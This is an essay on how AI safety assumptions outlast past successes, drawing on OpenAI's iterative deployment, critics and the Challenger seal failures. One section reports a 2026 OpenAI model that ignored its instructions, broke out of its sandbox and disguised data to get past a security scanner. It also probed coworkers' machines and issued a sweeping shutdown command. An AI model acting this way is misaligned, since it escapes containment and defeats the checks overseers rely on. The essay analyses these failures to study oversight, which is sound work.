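# How safety assumptions in AI development persist after past successes, and when they should be revised

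## What a safety assumption is, with examples from AI development

A safety assumption is a belief, stated or not, that must be true for a system to be as safe as its developer says. AI companies hold many such beliefs. They may assume that a model which behaves well in conversation will also behave well when it works on its own, or that a program running inside a closed test environment cannot reach anything outside it. Some of these beliefs rest on experiments, some on years of trouble-free use, and a few only on nobody having had a reason to doubt them. AI systems change every few months, and their uses change too, so a belief that was reasonable about one model can be wrong about its successor even if nothing has gone wrong in between. Researchers and developers disagree about how much confidence a record of success justifies, and about what should prompt a developer to recheck an assumption.

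*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method that RAND, an American research institute, developed for the US Army. It defines an assumption as an assertion about some characteristic of the future that underlies what an organisation does or plans to do. The definition leaves out whether the assertion is true, because people cannot agree on which assertions are facts. For example, some would call the claim that the Russian army will be the most significant military threat to the United States a judgement, while others would strongly defend it as a fact. An assumption is important if its negation would lead to significant changes in the plan. The Army's draft operational concept of 1990 assumed, among other things, that American troops would fight alongside those of other nations and that American long-range weapons would be effective. Only the assumption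 about the weapons is important in this sense, because the Army would carry on much as before if its allies stayed out of a particular war, but ineffective weapons would undermine the whole concept.

Dewar's later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, replaces "important" with "load-bearing", which is the better word. A safety assumption is load-bearing by definition, since the developer's claim fails if the assumption is false. It may also be unwritten. The RAND team identified 23 assumptions in the 1990 draft, 15 explicit and eight implicit. In the sample of nine that the team printed, only implicit ones arguably passed the test of importance. The sample is small and relies on the team's own judgement in hindsight, but it gives some reason to worry more about the assumptions missing from a document than about the ones in it.

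A safety doctrine is a settled set of safety assumptions, together with the practices based on them, that people in an organisation follow by default. Dewar and colleagues distinguish being right about the world from choosing the right response to it. For example, a laboratory could be right that short tests are a good guide to long use and still run the wrong short tests. People also tend to keep following a doctrine after they have forgotten the reasons for it. Dewar describes organisations that carry out a plan successfully and then forget the assumptions that made it work. Those assumptions become part of standard procedure and habit, where nobody can challenge them because everybody accepts them. He is reporting from experience with planners and gives no figures for how often this happens.

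A claim that an AI system is safe is incomplete without its deployment context, which is who uses the system, for what, with which tools and access, for how long and at what scale. Engineers in older industries already include this context in the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. The standard definition, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes, covers only "a given application in a given operating environment". *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) argues that the usual methods of testing AI hide the working conditions that determine whether a deployment succeeds, though its concern is buyers' value for money as much as safety. Suppose a company takes a model that has been answering questions in a chat window, gives it an email account and lets it work for a week. The model is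 the same, but assumptions that held in the chat window may no longer hold.

### How developers train a model and turn it into an agent

A language model is a very large network of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the network and adjusts the numbers so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. The resulting model has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but has no consistent manner, so it will continue whatever text it is given, whether a sermon or a ransom note.

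Everything after that is called post-training, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), gains in capability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply at this stage. The developer usually begins by training the model to imitate example conversations, then uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people choose the better of two answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the main model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Human judgement therefore reaches the main model only through the second model's predictions, and it covers only the situations people looked at, which might all be conversations.

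In reinforcement learning on tasks, the developer builds a small environment with a goal, such as a piece of software with a bug and a set of checks that a correct repair will pass. The model tries many times, and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. A program often does the scoring, which makes the method cheap to run but also allows reward hacking, where a model earns the score without doing the task as intended. This training plausibly also favours persistence, since an attempt that stops at the first obstacle earns nothing. Safety training can be part of any of these stages. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the current recipe for Claude, Anthropic's model family, as a mixture of documents that resemble pretraining text, example transcripts and a varied set of reinforcement learning environments.

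A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when other software runs some of that text as commands, returns the results and lets the model continue until it decides that it has finished. *Agents of Chaos* examines OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to lasting memory, tools, a scheduler and messaging channels. Each of these changes the deployment context. For example, memory can let a mistake affect what the agent does days later, a scheduler lets the agent act while its owner is asleep, and messaging lets strangers talk to it. The paper warns that small misunderstandings can grow into irreversible actions, even when the underlying model is strong at isolated tasks. An agent with a command line may already have run a bad suggestion that a person reading it in a chat could have ignored.

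### How developers check a model

Before releasing a model, developers run many evaluations, which test what it can do and how it tends to behave. Every evaluation is a sample, and the developer has to assume that it resembles what the model does in actual use. Some evaluations describe a scenario and ask the model what it would do. *Questionnaire responses do not capture the safety of AI agents* (2026) argues that the answers are unlikely to represent what an agent built on the same model does, partly because the method presumes that a model can and will report accurately on its own hypothetical conduct. A model may also recognize that it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this evaluation awareness among the reasons why reliable testing before release has become harder.

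A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits what a model can reach, so developers can observe behavior they would not want on a live network. Monitoring means having people or software watch a model's actions as they happen. OpenAI's post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how AI assistants commonly block disallowed actions and ask the user to approve sensitive ones. This approach judges each action separately. A monitor can instead follow the entire run and assess where the sequence of actions is heading, which takes more work and requires some idea of what a bad sequence looks like.

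The safety framework, which sits above these checks, is a developer's published policy that links levels of capability to required safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models, compares the twelve such policies that existed in December 2025. Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development. OpenAI's framework at that time had two capability levels. A model at the "High" level needed adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level needed them even during development. A framework depends on the checks below it, because a developer that underestimates a model's abilities will unknowingly apply the wrong level of safeguards.

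### Five assumptions and the conditions that supported them

| Assumption | What a developer rests on it | Conditions under which it looked sound |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational training governs all of a model's behaviour | Safety training that consists almost entirely of chats | People used the models mostly for chat, so training and use looked alike |
| Short tests predict long runs | Release decisions that follow from tests of a few steps | Real tasks were about as short as the tests |
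| A blocked model gives up | Treating an obstacle as a safeguard, even one that a determined intruder could get round | Models that met an obstacle stopped and went back to the user |
| The sandbox is sealed | Running risky tests inside it | Models made few serious attempts on the boundary, and nobody saw an escape |
| Written reasoning shows what the model is doing | Monitors that read the reasoning for signs of trouble | Models worked through hard problems in plain language and had no evident reason to disguise it |

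The evidence that these assumptions were ever sound is mostly the word of developers looking back. Kutasov and colleagues write that when Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, the vast majority of the data meant to make them helpful, honest and harmless was standard chat-based RLHF data, with no examples of an agent using tools. They say this had previously been sufficient for models that people used largely for chat. They are well placed to judge, but they offer no measurement of that earlier sufficiency. OpenAI recalls, also without giving a count, that when its previous models ran into the limits of a sandbox, they "would simply stop and return to the user". OpenAI recommends in the same post that tests match the length of the runs a model will make in actual use, which rightly implies that short tests are good enough when the use is short too.

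There is less support for relying on a model's written reasoning. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer or act, and a monitor can read them. OpenAI mentions one run in which those steps openly stated what the model was doing. This shows that the reasoning can be informative, but not how often it is. The explanation a model gives to a user is separate from these steps, so an assumption about the steps does not automatically apply to it.

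The assumptions in the table also reinforce each other. If models stop at the first obstacle, a sandbox will look secure whether or not it is. If all the tests are short, models will have little opportunity to show persistence, so they will look like they give up easily. A developer who finds a clean record for each of these assumptions may be counting the same evidence three times, because all three records could result from short runs.

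### False, expired and untested assumptions

A clean record like the sandbox's is compatible with three different situations. First, somebody may have misconfigured the sandbox on the day it went up and left a route to the internet open. The assumption that it was sealed was then always false, and no model got out only because none looked for a way. Second, getting out may have taken a full day of searching, when no model would search for more than a few minutes. The assumption was then true for those models, but it became false when the developer brought in a model that would search all day. Third, it may be that no model or human tester ever tried to get out. The assumption is then untested, and although it may be true, the months without incident are almost no evidence for it.

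Whether a failed assumption was always false or became false depends on how it is worded. In the case of the day-long search, the environment had a way out all along. "This environment has no way out" was therefore false from the first day, whereas "no model that we run will find the way out" was true until a model found it. Developers often leave the assumption unwritten, so they can choose the wording after the failure, and it is more comfortable to say that the assumption used to be true than to admit that it never was.

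The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If an assumption was always false, the developer has to check old runs for other problems that went unnoticed. If it expired, the old results still stand for the old systems, and the developer has to find what changed and what else depended on it. If it was never tested, the developer has to test it. Doubtful assumptions do not always fail, as two of Dewar's cases from outside AI show. In late 2000 he found that a manufacturer's plans assumed continued economic growth, and the market turned before the company had fully considered a downturn. In 1987 his team found that a proposed military doctrine implicitly assumed a lasting American lead in long-range weapons. That assumption was open to doubt at the time but later became more secure. Dewar and colleagues treat every assumption as a projection that holds for some period, so it makes little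 sense to call one vulnerable without specifying the period.

### Three views of what past success justifies

A developer with a clean record cannot tell from the inside which of these situations it is in, and there are three views about what it should do. The first is to keep the methods that have worked and correct them through use. Releasing systems in stages and learning from each release (iterative deployment) reveals problems that theory would miss, and a developer that drops a working method for fear of the unknown may lose real knowledge.

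Another view, drawn largely from the study of accidents, is that success itself makes organisations less careful. When people repeatedly depart from the rules without causing a disaster, they come to accept the departure as ordinary practice. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this the normalisation of deviance.

The remaining view is less about anyone's state of mind and more about whether the system has changed. Evidence about a model in one context does not automatically apply after either changes, so a developer who changes the model or the context must provide new evidence, however good the past record.

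These views differ less than they seem to, since both sides can treat a clean record as some evidence, but not proof, that the next system is safe. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* clearly states a developer's case for learning through use, but it calls insights from earlier models and training methods "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It adds that the company's safety framework provides for revision so that the framework does not become rigid as particular approaches become obsolete. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* had earlier said that the company would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and harms shifted. METR found some provision for updates in all twelve frameworks it compared.

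Developers can disagree about what to do when a system has changed somewhat and nothing has yet gone wrong. Some will carry on until there is evidence of trouble, while others will hold back until there is evidence of safety. A general promise to revise safety assumptions is compatible with both policies because it doesn't specify which observations would justify a revision.

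## The case for keeping methods that worked and correcting them through use

A team that has used a safety method for years knows which test questions produce misleading scores and which alarms are usually false. Nobody knows this about a replacement, even one that does well in tests. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) give an example from medicine. The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and it seemed accurate in internal tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which revealed the answer in testing but was no use on a new patient. Narayanan and Kapoor also list about 50 uses of software to predict how individuals will behave or fare, such as estimates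 of criminal or insurance risk. Most still rely on statistical techniques that are decades old, and they think safety is a major reason, because it is hard to foresee how a more complex model will fail.

Keeping the same test also lets a developer compare one model with the next. If the developer changes the test and the model together, either change could explain a better score. Running the old and new tests side by side for a while avoids this problem, but it takes time and means keeping the old test for at least one more generation. So there is a reasonable case for making small corrections to a method that works, and for asking anyone who wants to replace it to show that the replacement is better.

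### OpenAI's argument from continuity

OpenAI has adopted this approach as a general policy. Its 2025 post *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts two pictures of how developers will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do all cognitive tasks at least as well as a person. In the discontinuous picture, AI systems solve toy problems until one of them suddenly changes the world. Developers can learn little about that system from today's systems, so they can prepare only by rehearsing, which means treating weak systems with much more caution than they seem to need. In the continuous picture, AGI is one point along a series of increasingly useful systems. Each system is a fair guide to its successor, so the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. OpenAI says that it used to expect a discontinuous jump and now expects continuous progress.

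This doesn't yet justify releasing anything, because a developer could also study the current system in a laboratory. OpenAI argues that actual use reveals things that research does not. Its *Language model safety and misuse* covers the two years after June 2020, when the company began giving outside developers access to GPT-3. Misuse often took different forms from those the company had feared most, and the experience exposed limitations in existing tests. OpenAI also earned money from the policy it is judging, but its claim about misuse is easy to believe, because outside users will try things that no test team thinks of.

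Iterative deployment does not require a developer to release every model as soon as it is ready. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* reports that the company waited more than six months before deploying GPT-4 to study the model's capabilities and risks. The 2025 post says that OpenAI might limit a dangerous model to trusted users or a constrained environment, or release tools that the model developed while keeping the model itself private. These narrower releases still produce some experience of use, though less than a public release would.

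### The staged release of GPT-2

In its 2025 post, OpenAI gave GPT-2, a language model it had announced in February 2019, as an example of the outsized caution that makes sense only if progress is discontinuous. GPT-2 could write a few coherent paragraphs before drifting into non sequiturs. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that OpenAI withheld the full model and its source code because it feared misuse, but let a few news outlets try a demonstration version. OpenAI later released a partial version, and the full model some months after that. Many academic researchers thought the fears were overblown, and some suspected a publicity stunt.

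Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI and took part in the discussions about releasing GPT-2, rejected this account. He wrote on X that none of the caution depended on thinking of AGI as discontinuous. OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, and he saw this as foreshadowing iterative deployment. The sequence of events supports him. OpenAI now recommends releasing models in steps and learning between them, and a developer can do that whatever its view of AGI. OpenAI may still be right that GPT-2 needed less caution than it got.

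Brundage was more worried about where the post puts the burden of proof. As Nolan reports, he thought it treated concerns as alarmist unless there was overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. The post doesn't go that far, and it states elsewhere that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise. But its GPT-2 example does encourage the habit he describes. If the absence of harm shows that a precaution was excessive, successful precautions will look as mistaken as unnecessary ones.

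Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, accepts in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that GPT-2 turned out to cause no harm. But nobody knew what the full model would do when people were demanding its immediate release for anyone to download. Releasing it in stages let OpenAI test whether it was harmless while the company could still withdraw the model. His post quotes OpenAI as calling the old level of caution "disproportionate", but the word on OpenAI's page is now "outsized", so the company seems to have softened its wording.

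### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue for learning as one goes, but they rely on gradual adoption of AI rather than the gradual improvement in AI systems that OpenAI relies on. They expect people to take decades to put AI to consequential use, even if the underlying methods improve in sudden jumps. They compare AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, with self-driving cars. Developers improved both by letting them act and learning from the results. AlphaZero took a few hours, but the cars took more than two decades because a car can kill someone, so each round of driving could be only a little more ambitious than the last.

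Supporters of this approach conclude that a system will have to prove reliable in less critical settings long before anyone trusts it with consequential decisions. For example, a robot asked to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips. Its owners would then shut it down and redesign it, so a robot with this fault would never be put in charge of a factory. When failures still happen, institutions can add safeguards. Automated trading probably played a part in the Flash Crash of 2010, and the new curbs on trading that followed included circuit breakers.

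The argument depends on the less critical settings being similar enough to the critical ones. Narayanan and Kapoor mention "Sydney", an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that behaved erratically in long conversations. Its developers evidently hadn't expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns. Sydney was therefore an early failure of the assumption that short tests predict long runs, and it did little harm because the chatbot could only talk. Slow adoption also gives little protection inside an AI company, where staff can give a new model a week of unsupervised work without waiting for a hospital or a regulator to approve it.

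Later statements of the view have made its limits clearer. *AI as Normal Technology* recommends resilience, which means preparing society to cope with developments that nobody foresaw, and putting the main defences outside the model. For example, email filters can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or a machine wrote it. A companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, extends resilience from catastrophes to more diffuse risks. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct and useful unless or until there is a discontinuity. His example was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, though he said he was not losing sleep over it. This condition describes what would overturn the whole view, but it is less useful to a developer, who has to worry about much smaller jumps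 that break only one safeguard.

### A long-running model inside OpenAI

OpenAI reported a jump of this smaller kind on 20 July 2026. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing claim in geometry about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. OpenAI had designed it to work on its own for very long periods. When a limited group of staff used it under monitoring, OpenAI saw it behave in ways that its pre-deployment tests had not captured.

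In one incident, the model was working on a public competition to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to report its results only on Slack, the messaging service the company uses, but the competition's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the competition's instructions. Its sandbox blocked outside access, so it searched for about an hour, found a weakness in the sandbox and published the result. Earlier models had given up on this part of the task. In another incident, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was solving. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised what it was sending and tried again.

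OpenAI paused the model's internal use and turned the failures it had seen into new evaluations. It found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so it trained the model to remember them better. It also built a monitor that checks the whole trajectory of a run for signs that the model is getting around a restriction. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the model should continue. OpenAI also gave users better tools for inspecting long sessions.

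To test the monitoring, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards added. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI doesn't report how many situations it replayed or what share of the bad actions the old and new safeguards caught, so the improvement could have been from 10% to 40% or from 60% to 99%. It also acknowledges that the model would not necessarily attempt the same thing in a replay, because of randomness and because the reconstructed environments were imperfect. The replays also covered only failures that OpenAI already knew about and had drawn on when building the safeguards.

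The label "low severity" is also questionable. In one of the missed cases, the model looked through other machines and tried without good reason to get into some that belonged to other employees, but failed. In another, it issued a command that would have shut down every program it had permission to shut down, and did no damage only because the command timed out. OpenAI seems to have graded these actions partly by their results, but a judgement about the model should also consider what it tried to do.

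OpenAI then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. As defenders of proven methods would expect, the new monitor introduced a fault of its own by interrupting people too often. OpenAI had deliberately made the first version conservative and was still tuning it to reduce the interruptions.

### What learning from failure requires

OpenAI presents the episode as support for iterative deployment, arguing that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour and that starting with limited access let it find the gaps before many people were using the model. Critics can argue from the same facts that the old tests had become inadequate without anyone noticing. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, praises the pause and the candour of the report. But he sees no reflection on why the previous system caught the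 behaviour only after the fact, or on how the new one will catch unanticipated behaviour.

Both readings are correct, because the staged release worked and the tests failed. OpenAI knew it was building a model for long autonomous work, so it could have lengthened its safety tests without predicting any particular misbehaviour. Longer tests might have revealed the problem more easily, though they might also have missed these incidents. But the argument for iterative deployment is strongest for problems that are hard to foresee, and at least part of this one was foreseeable.

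A developer who relies on use to reveal false assumptions can correct them only after they fail, so the failures have to be visible, limited and reversible. In this case the failure was visible, since the model published its result and said openly that it was getting round the scanner. Mowshowitz points out that this may not be typical. Models seem to escape mostly to report that they have finished a task, so people find out, but they might not find out about an escape with some other purpose. The known incidents could then be a biased sample that makes escapes look more harmless than they are.

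Limited access also didn't confine the consequences to OpenAI. The company quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other entrants had already seen it, and six successive record-breaking entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Only a useful technique for training small models spread, but OpenAI could not have taken back something harmful either. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also shows that internal use is not always contained. It describes models that broke out of an internal evaluation that same July and compromised another company's systems.

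Some critics doubt that iterative deployment suits OpenAI's releases. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that the method works best when a developer releases systems very often and changes little between them, whereas some of OpenAI's systems could differ significantly from their predecessors. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, objected that a gradual release may still expose the public to harmful capabilities before the developer has dealt with them. Restricting early access to staff partly answers Chaudhry's objection, but it doesn't address Trager's concern about large changes between models.

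### Mowshowitz's objections and the replies to them

Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for now, with proper precautions. He suspects OpenAI chose it mainly for business reasons, and considers it a coincidence that safety considerations currently favor it too. In his 2025 post, he objects mostly to the assumption that progress will stay continuous in the respects that matter. He expects phase changes, after which existing precautions stop working or no longer match the threat, and he thinks several of OpenAI's releases since GPT-2 were plausibly discontinuous.

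Steady progress can produce a phase change of this kind. Suppose that a sandbox has a weakness that takes an hour to find, and that successive models search for 10, 20 and 40 minutes before giving up. All three leave the same clean record, but the next model searches for 80 minutes and escapes. The best reply is that the developer should have measured how long each model kept searching instead of whether it escaped, and would then have anticipated the problem two models earlier. This supports learning from current systems only if the developer knows what to measure, and a developer who has never seen an escape may not think to measure search time.

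Mowshowitz also argues that anyone who waits for visible effects from an exponential process will respond too late. For example, if the possible harm doubles with each release and a safeguard takes two releases to build, a developer who starts when the harm becomes noticeable will face four times as much by the time the safeguard is ready. A developer can avoid this by keeping new models in limited use until the safeguard exists, as OpenAI did when it paused the long-running model. This delays wider release, and competitors may not be willing to wait as long.

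Mowshowitz's next objection concerns defence in depth, the practice of stacking several safeguards so that all must fail before anything goes wrong. If each of four safeguards misses one attack in ten and they fail independently, one attack in 10,000 gets through. But Mowshowitz expects that a model skilled enough to get round one safeguard will usually get round the others, and in the extreme case one attack in ten gets through all four. He grants that the layers are more useful against misuse and ordinary malfunctions. Defences outside the model, which Narayanan and Kapoor prefer, help somewhat because a bank's payment controls do not depend on whether the model's training worked. A capable enough model might defeat those controls too, though it would first have to learn about the bank.

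Mowshowitz finds it strange to respond to uncertainty about safety with a deployment that cannot be undone. OpenAI largely concedes the point by proposing deployment to trusted users and in constrained environments. He is more relaxed about releases that stay closed, because the developer has better options if something goes wrong, and he thinks developers can responsibly move much faster with them.

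The objection most relevant to the July 2026 episode is that OpenAI treated the symptoms. Mowshowitz argues that iteration works if the developer uses it to find the underlying problem, and that a developer who only patches each new incident is heading for a serious failure. On his reading, the model still puts its goal above its instructions, and the new safeguards mostly catch its attempts to get around them. OpenAI can reply that it looked for a cause, found that models were losing track of instructions, and trained for this, after which the model stayed aligned through longer runs. That could explain the GitHub incident, where the model had two conflicting instructions and followed the wrong one. It doesn't explain the scanner incident well, because there the model wrote that it was deliberately getting around a control. OpenAI gives no figures for how often the retrained model still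 makes such attempts, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the training and how much from the monitor.

In 2025 Mowshowitz had approved of iterative deployment only if developers also used it to work out when to stop. OpenAI did stop, and went without a valuable model while it worked on the safeguards. But OpenAI did not state in its post what level of missed actions would have led it to keep the model offline.

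## The case that success makes organisations less careful

A team that has not decided in advance how much failure is too much tends to compare each new fault with the ones it has already survived. If the last fault did no harm and the new one is only slightly worse, the new one seems acceptable and becomes the standard for judging the next. Vaughan found this pattern in the decisions that led to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, and based her idea of the normalisation of deviance on it. The pattern can develop without anyone breaking a rule or gambling with lives. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, stress that on her account the people who approved the launch were competent and sincerely believed it was safe. Over several years they had changed their idea of what counted as a dangerous fault.

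The claim that success makes people careless is too vague to check, though. At least five different processes could produce the effect, and an organisation can have one without the others.

### How success can reduce caution

Suppose a model in a test finds a way out of its sandbox and tries to send a file through, but the receiving server happens to be down. Nothing left the sandbox, so a log that records only outcomes will show that containment held. The developer will later cite this longer clean record as evidence that the sandbox is good enough for a more capable model, even though the near miss should have lowered confidence in it. OpenAI seems to have made a mild form of the same mistake when it gave a low severity grade to a shutdown command that happened to time out.

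Success can also shift the burden of proof. Developers usually have to show that a new product is safe before it is first approved. By the twentieth approval, people expect the next one and have made plans that depend on it, so anyone who wants to stop has to justify stopping. That person can rarely prove that the product is unsafe, because the most convincing proof would be an accident. The twenty-first approval therefore goes ahead despite a gap in knowledge that would have blocked the first.

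Barbara Levitt and James March's *Organizational Learning* (1988) describes a further process, called the competency trap. An organisation gets good results from a method, so it uses the method more and becomes better at it. An alternative might be better in the long run, but it does worse in a trial because nobody has practised it. For example, a laboratory's testers might find 70% of a model's faults with the short tests they have used for years, but only 50% on their first attempt at week-long tests, even though they would find 90% with a year's practice. If the laboratory compares the methods after a month, it will keep the short tests. Repeating the comparison later will give the same result, because the testers still won't have had the year's practice.

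The laboratory in this example has not relaxed any standard, and its staff may be getting more skilful every month. Defenders of familiar methods rightly count this skill as an advantage. It becomes a trap only if the organisation never practises the alternative enough to compare the two fairly.

The burden of a safety margin is much easier to see than its benefit. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen describes an organisation as working inside three boundaries. It goes bankrupt if it crosses the first, overloads its staff if it crosses the second, and has accidents if it crosses the third. Managers try to save money and staff try to reduce their workload, and both efforts move the organisation towards the third boundary. People notice costs and workload every day, but they may not know where the accident boundary is until they cross it. For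 example, a developer that tests each model for three weeks knows what the third week costs but can't see the accidents it prevented. If the developer cuts that week and nothing happens, two weeks becomes normal, and the second week may be cut next.

Rasmussen thought that layers of defence could make this worse. When one team uses up its safety margin, the other layers prevent any visible harm, so nobody learns that the margin has gone. For example, the people who maintain a sandbox and the people who run a monitor might each become less careful because they are relying on the other safeguard.

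The remaining process is structural secrecy, Vaughan's term for the way an organisation's ordinary structure keeps information from the people who need it, even when nobody is hiding anything. A specialist writes 20 pages about a fault, a manager reduces them to one, and the manager's superior hears that somebody has looked into it. Each step is sensible, because senior people can't read everything, but the caveats tend to disappear first. Past success affects what people leave out, since a fault that has appeared several times without doing harm doesn't seem worth a senior person's attention.

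Some of these processes, most clearly structural secrecy, are organisational and would mostly disappear if one careful person made all the decisions. Others are errors in reasoning from evidence, which even a researcher working alone can make. She can count a near miss as a success, look only at the data that seem relevant, or read an ambiguous result as confirming what she already believes. Fixing one kind of problem doesn't fix the other, so an organisation may need both to improve its analysis and to make sure that analysis reaches the person who decides.

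### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) traced the loss to a failed joint in the right-hand booster rocket. Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint between segments (a field joint), and another pair sealed the joint at the nozzle. A layer of putty shielded the rings from burning gas. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings, so by the original standard any burn on a ring was a failure.

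Thiokol had the first warning in 1977, four years before the shuttle flew. It filled a booster case with pressurised water and found that the joint opened slightly, though its engineers had predicted that it would close. Thiokol thought this was unimportant. An engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable", but NASA kept the design. On the second flight, in November 1981, gas eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches. According to the Rogers Commission, nobody reported this at the top-level review before the third flight.

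In December 1982 Marshall's managers accepted that the backup ring might not work once the joint had opened, and they reclassified the joint as having no backup. NASA's rules required a backup, so officials waived the requirement the following March. But managers at both organisations kept making decisions as if the joint had one. More than two years after the reclassification, a top-level review accepted the damage to the rings partly on grounds of "redundancy".

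The tenth flight, in February 1984, damaged two more primary rings. Thiokol calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and found in the laboratory that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing. NASA used this margin of about 5% to officially allow flights with some erosion, a kind of damage the designers had not expected.

Then a flight in April 1985 broke the limit. The primary ring in one nozzle joint never sealed and lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and the gas reached the backup ring. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, which should have stopped flights until NASA had resolved the problem or found good reason to think it would not recur. He waived the constraint for six flights in a row. He told the Commission that reviewers had to check whether the latest damage was within their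 "experience base". This was a poor safeguard because every flight that returned with damage expanded the experience base.

Before each flight, technicians pumped air into the joints to check for leaks. Mulloy believed the April failure happened because the pressure had been too low to reveal a faulty ring behind the putty. NASA therefore raised the pressure for the nozzle joints, as it had already done for the field joints. But high-pressure air also blew holes in the putty, through which hot gas could reach the rings. The Rogers Commission found damage to nozzle rings on 12% of flights at the lowest test pressure, 56% at the next and 88% at the highest. Witnesses from NASA and Thiokol said they had known that the check could cause this. The check may still have been worth doing, since a ring that cannot seal is worse than a scorched one, but NASA was justifying flights partly with a test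 that damaged the system.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared the process to Russian roulette. He said NASA lowered its standards a little after each flight "because we got away with it last time".

### The night before the launch

On 27 January, Thiokol's engineers learned that the air would be about 26°F when Challenger was due to launch the next morning. The coldest previous launch had been a year earlier, with the rings at 53°F. On that flight, hot gas had got past a field joint's primary ring for the first time, and the engineers found that it had blackened the grease behind the ring. The engineers feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal the joint in the fraction of a second available. In a teleconference with NASA that evening, Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F.

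George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights under the existing rules. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about 30. Two of its engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice president then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Thiokol changed its recommendation.

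Lund's testimony to the Rogers Commission is the best evidence that the burden of proof had moved. In his experience, Marshall had always made Thiokol show that it was ready to fly. That night he was trying to show that it wasn't, and "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work". He didn't notice the change until several days later. Someone on the call had asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, but he couldn't. NASA and Thiokol had no good measurement of the risk at that temperature. In an ordinary review, that gap would have been a reason to delay the launch, but here it weakened the case for delay.

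The data on past flights seemed to support Mulloy, but the managers had looked only at flights with damaged field joints. The temperatures on those flights were 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F, with no obvious pattern. A participant pointed out that hot gas had also passed a ring on the flight at 75°F. The Rogers Commission included the flights without damage and found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, compared with only three of the 20 at 66°F or above.

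These counts match the Commission's own flight table only for field joints, and the 20 warm flights include one whose boosters sank before anyone could inspect them. The table also allows some other comparisons:

| Flights compared | Damaged at 63°F or below | Damaged at 66°F or above |
|---|---|---|
| Field joints, as the Commission counted | 4 of 4 | 3 of 20 |
| Field joints, without the lost boosters | 4 of 4 | 3 of 19 |
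| Field joints, only after NASA raised their test pressure to 200 psi | 4 of 4 | 2 of 11 |
| Field and nozzle joints together, without the lost boosters | 4 of 4 | 10 of 19 |

If temperature had made no difference, all four cold flights would have been among the seven with damaged field joints only about once in 250 times. The cold flights all came after NASA raised the test pressure, which also caused damage, but the contrast remains among the later flights alone, where chance would produce it about once in 90 times. The contrast is much weaker when the nozzle joints are included, as chance would then produce it about once in nine times. The field joints are the right ones to look at, because one of them failed on Challenger and the engineers were most worried about them. Still, four flights is a small sample, and the dividing line between cold and warm flights is easier to choose after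 seeing the data.

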